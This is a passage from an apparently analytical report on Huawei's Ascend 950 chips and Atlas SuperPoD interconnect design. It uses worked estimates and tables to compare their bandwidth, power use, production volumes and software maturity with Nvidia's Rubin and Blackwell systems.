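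Xu released version 2.0 of the specification, and the survey dates version 2.1 to September 2026. Other companies can download the specification and build compatible products, but Huawei's implementation in the Ascend 950 is closed.

Customers can connect the SuperPoDs in a SuperCluster with either RoCE or UBoE, which carries UnifiedBus over Ethernet and works with their existing Ethernet switches. Xu recommended UBoE, saying it had lower latency and higher reliability than RoCE and needed fewer switches and optical modules. He gave no figures for these advantages.

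### How the chips are connected

Liao and colleagues build their network in four levels:

1. **Board:** eight chips, each with a direct link to the other seven.
2. **Cabinet:** eight boards. Each chip also has a direct link to its counterpart on the seven other boards, so any two of the 64 chips are at most two steps apart.
3. **Pod:** 16 cabinets in a four-by-four grid, each with direct links to the others in its row and column. This makes 1,024 chips.
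4. **SuperPoD:** eight pods joined by large switches, for 8,192 chips.

Like the paper's design, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD has 64 chips in each of its 128 compute cabinets. However, Xu promised optical links between all the cabinets, while the paper's design uses electrical cables between neighbouring ones.

The design saves money by providing the most bandwidth over short distances. Liao and colleagues found that about 97% of the traffic in training a two-trillion-parameter model came from two ways of splitting the work that mostly involve nearby chips. In their simulations, which Huawei ran itself and calibrated against prototype hardware, the network came within 7% of the training performance of a fully switched one and was about twice as cost-effective.

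Xu said that the Atlas 900 A3 had "fully validated" UnifiedBus 1.0. According to *StrataCL* (2026), that machine's 384 chips communicate through two levels of switches. Its success is therefore weaker evidence for a network that relies on direct links and has 21 times as many chips.

### Does it work as one computer?

The 16 PB/s in Xu's speech is the sum of what all the chips can send into the network. The bandwidth guaranteed between two particular chips is much lower. In the UB-Mesh design, each chip has 72 lanes, of which 16 leave the cabinet by default. Applying that division to the 950's 2 TB/s gives:

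| Destination | Lanes per chip | Bandwidth per chip |
|---|---|---|
| All destinations together | 72 | 2 TB/s |
| One directly linked chip in the same cabinet | 4 | 0.11 TB/s |
| All other cabinets | 16 | 0.44 TB/s |
| Other pods | 4 | 0.11 TB/s |

The 4-lane figures are inferred from the paper's totals by assuming that the 56 lanes inside the cabinet are spread evenly over 14 neighbours, and that all outgoing lanes not used for direct links between cabinets go to the switches between pods.

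If every chip sent data to other pods at once, each would get about an eighteenth of its nominal bandwidth, roughly what one port on an ordinary network card provides. Two chips can get much more when traffic is light, because the routing system also uses indirect paths. The Atlas 950 may divide its lanes differently, but neither the speech nor the paper gives the division. Neither gives a measured bandwidth between distant chips under full load, or a measured time for an operation involving all 8,192 chips.

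Xu said the Atlas 950 SuperPoD trains at 4.91 million tokens per second, but he didn't name the model. He called this a 17-fold improvement on the Atlas 900 A3. Since the new machine has 21 times as many chips, each would train about 20% more slowly than the A3's 910C. The Ascend 950's lower 16-bit speed could explain this, as could time lost to communication.

Huawei's *UnifiedBus (UB) Service Core Software Architecture Reference Design* (2025) notes that traditional Linux manages memory and devices within one node. To let software treat the SuperPoD as a single computer, Huawei adds a layer of services that provides common addresses and lets one node borrow another's spare memory. Programs can use remote memory as if it were local, but it is still slower to reach.

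### A model that suits the design, and one that doesn't

A mixture-of-experts model contains many smaller networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, for example, sends each token to eight of 256 experts. Spreading the experts over many chips gives each chip fewer parameters to store and read, but the chips then have to send tokens to one another.

The survey works through a case in which each chip handles 512 tokens and all the chosen experts are on other chips. Each chip sends 117 MB per layer, counting the results it returns, and the survey allows 0.5 to 1 millisecond for this. With perfectly even traffic and the lane division above, the transfers would take:

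| Where the experts are | Time |
|---|---|
| On separate servers, with one 100 GB/s network port per chip | 1.2 ms |
| In one cabinet (64 chips) | 0.13 ms |
| In one pod (1,024 chips) | 0.5 ms |
| Across all eight pods | 0.9 ms |

The estimates allow for data that must pass through an intermediate chip or cabinet. If Huawei's 2 TB/s counts both directions together, each of the last three times doubles. The design suits this model very well inside a cabinet, but loses most of its advantage once the experts are spread over the whole SuperPoD. Spreading them that far is also largely unnecessary, since 64 chips hold 9.2 TB at 144 GB each, and the survey's largest example, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2.8 TB at one byte each.

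A dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, gains much less from extra chips when it has to answer one user quickly. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers. The survey assumes two exchanges between chips per layer, so each token requires 252 exchanges, one after another. Each message is only about 33 kilobytes, so latency matters far more than bandwidth. At Xu's 2.1 microseconds per exchange, they take 0.53 milliseconds in total, however many chips share the work:

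- **64 chips:** 1.6 ms to read the parameters (at one byte each) + 0.53 ms = 2.1 ms per token
- **1,024 chips:** 0.1 ms + 0.53 ms = 0.63 ms per token

Sixteen times as many chips make the model only 3.4 times faster. The real gain would be smaller, because exchanging data among 1,024 chips takes longer than exchanging it inside a cabinet. An operator would usually do better to run 16 copies of the model, one per cabinet, and serve 16 times as many users.

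### What Huawei has delivered

Huawei first publicly showed a physical Atlas 950 SuperPoD on 17 July 2026, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. It had 16 compute cabinets, 1,024 chips and a peak of 1 EFLOPS in FP8, according to 凤凰网科技's *华为昇腾950超节点真机亮相WAIC 2026，1024卡集群部署* (2026). It had a stated round-trip latency of 3 microseconds and 256 TB of common address space, more than the 147 TB that 1,024 chips with 144 GB each would hold. The rest may be CPU memory, since 陶 (2026), in *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号*, counts 16 CPUs in each cabinet.

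This is an eighth of the planned maximum and exactly one pod in the UB-Mesh design. A machine that size doesn't need the switches between pods, so running it can't test how well those switches work.

In September 2026 Huawei said it had deployed more than 1,000 SuperPoDs. Some reports do not say which model this figure refers to, but TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) specifies that these were older 910C systems. That fits the earlier counts for the 384-chip machine, which were over 300 in September 2025 and over 750 in July 2026, the latter from 李 (2026), *华为昇腾384超节点商用超750套，950超节点“接棒*. Huawei described Ascend 950 SuperPoDs as in commercial use but did not say how many.

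Huawei Cloud's service also uses a 1,024-chip system, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026) confirms that the service opened on schedule, in China on 30 September and overseas on 30 November. Huawei says it can sustain training for 40 days and recover from a failure within 10 minutes. These are design targets, and by early December the service had not yet been open overseas for 40 days.

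The first 950DT cluster for foreign customers began operating in mid-November in a city on China's southern coast. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts its cost at 1 billion yuan, or about $150 million. At Epoch AI's assumed price of $20,000 per chip, that would buy 7,500 chips and leave nothing for buildings, cooling or networking, so the cluster is unlikely to contain a full SuperPoD.

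No public report up to early December 2026 describes a running system with 8,192 chips. Even ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive to Smash Computing Bottlenecks* (2026) gives 1,024 chips for the machine due to be exhibited in October. Huawei's deadline is the end of December, and because Xu promised "up to" 8,192 chips, the company can reasonably say it has already delivered an Atlas 950 SuperPoD. The SuperCluster is much further off, since it needs 64 full SuperPoDs and more 950DTs than Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

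### The smaller Ascend 960 machine

The Ascend 960 SuperPoD that Wang described in September 2026 has 4,096 chips, far fewer than the 15,488 Xu planned for the Atlas 960 SuperPoD. Its peak FP8 performance equals that of a full Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which has twice as many chips, but is only about a quarter of what Xu announced for the Atlas 960.

The main novelty is near-packaged optics (NPO). Optical modules usually plug in at the edge of a circuit board, so signals cross the board as electricity before they become light. Near-packaged optics convert the signals beside the chip, which shortens the electrical path and saves power. Huawei calls its version Hi-ONE. TechNode reports that 5,500 Hi-ONE units replace 40,000 conventional modules, save more than 550 kilowatts and bring the system's availability to 99.8%. A figure of 48,000 conventional modules also circulates, but its origin is unclear.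 The saving is about 14 watts per module replaced if the number is 40,000, or 11 watts if it is 48,000.

Huawei hasn't said whether this machine replaces the 15,488-chip design. It could be a first, smaller version, like the 1,024-chip Atlas 950, since the larger design wasn't due until the end of 2027. But Wang presented 4,096 chips as the new machine's maximum, which would fit a replacement. If 4,096 is the new limit, a SuperCluster of a million chips would need 245 SuperPoDs instead of 65, and more of its traffic would have to use the slower network between them.

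## How the plans compare with Nvidia's systems

Xu was "pretty confident" that the Atlas 950 SuperPoD would remain the world's most powerful for the next few years. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's chips are three to four years behind Nvidia's, and that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Xu's claim and Epoch AI's estimates can both be true because Xu compared scale-up domains, while Epoch AI compared single chips and a year's production.

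### One system against another

Xu mainly compared the Atlas 950 SuperPoD with Nvidia's NVL144, a one-cabinet system with new Rubin chips that was then planned for the second half of 2026. He said the SuperPoD would have 56.8 times as many processors, 6.7 times the computing power, 15 times the memory and 62 times the interconnect bandwidth. The ratios match the specifications Nvidia had announced, which Wccftech lists as 1.2 EFLOPS in FP8, 75 TB of "fast memory" and 260 TB/s of interconnect bandwidth.

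The processor count is misleading because the NVL144 has 144 large dies in only 72 packages. Huawei counts packages, so the true ratio is 114 to 1. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis predicted that the NVL144 name would cause constant confusion, and Nvidia has since changed it to NVL72. The memory comparison is also misleading, because Nvidia's 75 TB includes memory attached to the CPUs, while Huawei's 1,152 TB is only the memory in the Ascend packages. The Rubin chips themselves have 20.7 TB, so Huawei's system has 56 times as much memory on its AI chips.

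Comparing the SuperPoD's 160 cabinets with one Nvidia cabinet doesn't help a customer much, since anyone who needs more computing power can buy more Nvidia cabinets. The table uses Nvidia's current specifications for the Rubin system, which is now shipping, and adds a column for seven Nvidia cabinets, the number needed to match the SuperPoD's FP8 performance.

| | Atlas 950 SuperPoD (planned maximum) | One Rubin NVL72 | Seven Rubin NVL72s |
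|---|---|---|---|
| Cabinets | 160 | 1 | 7 |
| Chips (packages) | 8,192 | 72 | 504 |
| FP8 | 8 EFLOPS | 1.26 EFLOPS | 8.8 EFLOPS |
| FP4, dense | 16 EFLOPS | 2.52 EFLOPS | 17.6 EFLOPS |
| Memory on the AI chips | 1,152 TB | 20.7 TB | 145 TB |
| Memory bandwidth | 33 PB/s | 1.4 PB/s | 9.8 PB/s |
| Scale-up bandwidth, total | 16 PB/s | 0.22 PB/s | 1.5 PB/s |

Nvidia also gives a higher, "sparse" FP4 rating of 3.6 EFLOPS per cabinet, which assumes the chip can skip some multiplications by zero. The SuperPoD's lead is 4.4-fold against this rating, compared with 6.3-fold against the dense one. The dense rating is probably the fairer comparison, since Huawei's FP4 figure is exactly twice its FP8 figure, as is Nvidia's dense FP4 figure.

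For the same arithmetic throughput, Huawei's machine would have eight times the memory and more than three times the memory bandwidth, a real advantage in decode. The interconnect advantage is harder to use. Seven Nvidia cabinets can exchange about 0.23 PB/s over their slower scale-out network, while the lane division estimated earlier for Huawei's design allows about 0.9 PB/s between its eight pods. Over long distances, the advantage is therefore about fourfold rather than 62-fold.

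Huawei's approach of using more but weaker chips has worked on a smaller scale. According to zhangxinyue (2025), SemiAnalysis found that Huawei's 384-chip CloudMatrix outperformed Nvidia's equivalent by using about five times as many chips, each a third as powerful. But a Rubin has 17.5 times the FP8 speed of an Ascend 950. Xu has talked about using ten chips where a competitor uses five, but Huawei would need about 88 Ascend 950s to match the FP8 speed of five Rubins.

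The 1,024-chip machine that Huawei exhibited in July 2026 is slower in FP8 than a single Rubin cabinet, though it has about seven times the memory. In the headline of *Представлен суперкомпьютер Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD с 256 ТБ памяти*, Jin (2026) nevertheless calls it several times faster than the NVL144.

Xu also said that the SuperPoD would beat the NVL576, which Nvidia planned for 2027, "on all fronts". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin GPUs in 2026, Rubin Ultra in 2027* lists that system at 5 EFLOPS in FP8 and 15 in FP4, in one cabinet. Huawei's 160 cabinets would provide 60% more compute in FP8 but only 7% more in FP4.

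Nvidia's plans have changed since then. By March 2026 the name NVL576 referred to a system of several cabinets, according to Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia*. Its 576 packages would reach about 22 EFLOPS in FP4, well ahead of the Atlas 950, at the 38 PFLOPS per package that Epoch AI assumes for Rubin Ultra. However, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026) relays a SemiAnalysis report that manufacturing problems have delayed the 144-package cabinet by more than a year, and that the NVL576 will probably also be delayed or ship in low volume. Nvidia replied only that "our roadmap is intact". If the report is right, Nvidia's largest scale-up domain will stay at 72 packages through 2027, and Xu's claim against Nvidia is more likely to hold than when he made it.

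Xu's broader claim to the world's most powerful SuperPoD doesn't hold up against Google's TPU v7 pod, which connects 9,216 chips, according to Epoch AI. In its data-centre figures, Epoch AI rates each chip at about 2.3 times Nvidia's H100, which has an FP8 peak of 1.98 PFLOPS. A pod would therefore have about 42 EFLOPS, five times the planned maximum of the Atlas 950. Communication speed in Google's pod depends on where the chips sit, but that is also true of Huawei's.

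### The SuperCluster and the largest data centres

Xu compared the Atlas 950 SuperCluster with Colossus, the Memphis data centre built by Elon Musk's xAI, which he called the world's largest computing cluster. He said Huawei's cluster would have 2.5 times as many processors and 1.3 times the computing power. Epoch AI estimated that Colossus had the computing power of about 210,000 Nvidia H100s in September 2025. That is 416 EFLOPS in FP8, so Xu's ratio of 1.3 is about right for the SuperCluster's 524 EFLOPS. But Epoch AI's dataset already included a larger site, Amazon's data centre for Anthropic in New Carlisle, with the computing power of 300,000 H100s, or 594 EFLOPS.

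Xu was also comparing a machine due at the end of 2026 with one that existed in 2025. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that xAI's next site has had 2.2 ZFLOPS of 8-bit computing since June 2026. This is about four times the planned total for the Atlas 950 SuperCluster, and slightly more than the 2 ZFLOPS Huawei planned for the Atlas 960 SuperCluster at the end of 2027. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, reached a similar size in November, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*. These are whole sites, which may run many separate jobs, while Huawei describes a SuperCluster as one machine.

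IEEE ComSoc lists electricity consumption as another weakness of Huawei's approach. Huawei's speech gave no power figures, but Epoch AI's entry for a Huawei data centre at Horinger allows a rough estimate. Epoch AI expects the site to add about 105,000 chips, most of them 950DTs, and 181 megawatts. That is about 1.7 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the servers and network. At that rate, a SuperCluster would need about 900 megawatts, nearly as much as Colossus 2, but would have only a quarter of its computing power.

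The comparison with Rubin is worse for Huawei. Nvidia's planning figures for a 100-megawatt site are 40,000 Rubin chips and 700 EFLOPS in FP8, so matching the SuperCluster would take about 30,000 chips and 75 megawatts. Nvidia's number is a vendor's best case, and Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* warns that its power estimates can easily be off by a factor of 1.4, but neither caveat is nearly enough to explain a twelvefold difference in power.

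### One chip against another

In Epoch AI's comparison, the Ascend 950 has about half the FP8 speed of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, and the 950DT has similar memory bandwidth to the H100. Nvidia's B300, from its Blackwell generation, reaches 13.5 PFLOPS in FP4, nearly seven times the Ascend 950's 2 PFLOPS. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead to reach 17.5 times in 2027 as it moves to Rubin.

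Epoch AI wrote this before Huawei moved the 960DT forward to the first quarter of 2027, and the 17.5 depends on the old schedule, because it compares Rubin with the 950. With the new chips, Rubin's lead would be:

| | FP8 | FP4, dense | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| over the 950DT | 17.5× | 17.5× | 4.8× |
| over the 960DT | 8.8× | 8.8× | 2× |
| over the 960PR (reported figures) | 8.8× | 4.4× | 8× |

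The earlier date therefore halves the gap that Epoch AI expected for most of 2027, provided Huawei ships the 960DT in quantity. It changes the estimated lag of three to four years less, and by how much depends on the measure:

- **FP8:** the 960DT only matches the H100, more than four years after Nvidia began shipping it.
- **FP4:** Epoch AI expected the 970 to be the first Ascend to approach the B200, four years after that chip's arrival in late 2024. If the reported 8 PFLOPS is right, the 960PR will have the speed planned for the 970 by the third quarter of 2027, which cuts the lag to under three years.
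- **Memory bandwidth:** the 960DT's 9.6 TB/s exceeds Blackwell's 8 TB/s, a little over two years later.

In *China's AI superchip set to reshape the 'arms race'*, Thompson (2026) presents the 960DT as a rival to Nvidia's current chips. The comparison is reasonable for memory but not for arithmetic. Nvidia's next generation, Feynman, is due in 2028 with stacked layers of logic made on a much newer process. Epoch AI calculates that this would give it nearly four times as many transistors per square millimetre of chip as the Ascends of that year.

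Huawei compares better when price is taken into account. Epoch AI assumes $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for a B300. At those prices the B300 offers 3.4 times as much FP4 speed per dollar, but the two chips tie on memory bandwidth per dollar. The 950DT may be cheaper than that. Reuters' sources, in RTHK's *Huawei ascends in chip stakes with giant orders* (2026), gave a price of about 50,000 yuan for the 950PR and 70,000 yuan, or roughly $10,000, for a premium version with faster HBM. They also said the 950PR uses traditional DDR memory, which supports Epoch AI's doubts that its memory is HBM. If the premium version is the 950DT, it would offer twice the B300's bandwidth per dollar, and the B300's lead in FP4 speed per dollar would shrink to about 1.7 times. These prices cover only the chips, and a buyer also has to pay for the extra cabinets, cables and electricity.

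### A year's output

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's production from the number of chips each source of memory could support, because it thinks memory is the scarcest component. It estimates 1.5 million Ascends for 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The last column of the table uses Epoch AI's conversion, which divides each chip's peak FP8 performance by the H100's. For the 910C, it uses the FP16 peaks of both chips instead.

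| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | non-HBM, probably Chinese | 379,000 |
| 910C | 430,000 | stockpiled and smuggled HBM | 340,000 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 121,000 |
| 950DT | 80,000 | smuggled HBM | 40,000 |
| **Total** | **1.5 million** | | **880,000** |

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s, so Huawei's share would be 3.8%. Even at the ends of Epoch AI's confidence intervals that most favor Huawei, the share is only 6%.

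Parts of the estimate are uncertain, though not by enough to bring Huawei's output anywhere near Nvidia's. The 750,000 figure for the 950PR is a shipping plan, and Reuters' sources said in March that full-scale shipments would start only in the second half of the year. Epoch AI also assumes that every 950PR delivers the full 1 PFLOPS in FP8. If they are all the 28-core version used in the Atlas 350, the total falls to about 806,000. The smuggling estimate is based on unusual rises in revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory, and Epoch AI calls it highly speculative.

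A full Atlas 950 SuperCluster needs 64 SuperPoDs, or 524,288 Ascend 950DT chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 320,000 of these chips in 2026, enough for 39 full SuperPoDs if Huawei sells none of them in any other form.

SemiAnalysis published the more favourable view of Huawei's factories ten days before Xu's speech. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) argued that the supply of logic dies would soon stop limiting production. SMIC needed at most 20,000 wafers a month to make millions of Ascend dies, and they expected SMIC to have advanced capacity for 60,000 a month in 2026. With enough memory, Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs that year.

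Patel and colleagues were much more pessimistic about the memory. Chinese firms had bought about 13 million HBM stacks before US controls took full effect, including 7 million from Samsung in the final month, and this supply was running out. They expected CXMT to make only about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. They wrote that Huawei would make fewer than a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM.

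Huawei got around this with the 950PR, which accounts for half of Epoch AI's total and probably uses no HBM. Patel and colleagues had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for serving leading models at scale. Their objection is reasonable for decode, but they didn't account for a chip built mainly for prefill.

The HBM shortage will last. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia would produce nearly 200 times as much computing power in 2026 and about 100 times as much in 2028. The 2026 lead would come from having 73 times as much usable HBM and 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte. By 2028, Nvidia's advantage in HBM falls to 11 times as CXMT expands, while its advantage in computing power per gigabyte rises to nine times. More memory would then help Huawei less than better chips would. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic HBM supply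 in 2028, which Epoch AI considers implausible, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

Demand for Huawei's chips is strong. Reuters' sources said that ByteDance and Alibaba planned to order the 950PR after successful tests, and according to Peddie, Huawei admitted in September 2026 that it couldn't make enough chips to meet demand. These reports are good evidence that Huawei has customers, though many of them can't freely buy Nvidia's best chips. After Xu's speech, The Star's *Huawei bypasses Nvidia AI chips in touting key breakthrough for China* (2025) reported analysts' doubts about whether Huawei could manufacture at the scale he described, and the shortage supports those doubts.

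### Software and delivered performance

All these comparisons use theoretical peaks, and software determines how much of the peak a customer gets. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis test in which the same Nvidia cabinet produced 1,920 tokens per second per GPU with one serving program and 9,228 with another. This nearly fivefold difference is almost as large as the hardware gap between the 950 and the B300.

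Huawei is weakest in its software, CANN. Epoch AI says that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on hand, and went back to Nvidia. Patel and colleagues also wrote that Huawei's chips had delayed DeepSeek's next model, and that DeepSeek still generated most of its tokens on Western hardware. Training is harder than inference because thousands of chips have to stay synchronized for weeks.

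Tom's Hardware argues that the SuperPoD's size also makes it harder to program than Nvidia's systems, which reach a given speed with far fewer chips. Huawei's developers have to divide work among thousands of processors, and handle their failures, for jobs that Nvidia's customers can run in a few cabinets.

Huawei's software seems to have improved since then. Reuters' sources said customers were happier with the 950PR because it responded faster and was more compatible with CUDA, which would make existing models easier to move across. Huawei has also made many of CANN's components open source and is connecting Ascend to PyTorch and vLLM, widely used programs for building and serving models. Epoch AI thinks the improvement could become self-reinforcing, as Chinese labs short of computing power find and fix CANN's faults, but it still puts CANN years behind CUDA. *Huawei AI Chips*, by the marketing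 consultancy ChoZan, says that DeepSeek V4 is optimised to run on Huawei's hardware. Even if that is true, it doesn't show that Ascend chips can train a model, because the claim is only about running a finished one.

The main figures for the 950 are so far Huawei's own projections, and an independent benchmark would settle much of the comparison with Nvidia. Xu said the Atlas 950 SuperPoD would generate 19.6 million tokens per second, or about 2,400 per chip. The per-chip figure is within the range SemiAnalysis measured for Nvidia's GPUs, but Xu did not say which model the system would run or what speed each user would get, and either could change the figure severalfold.
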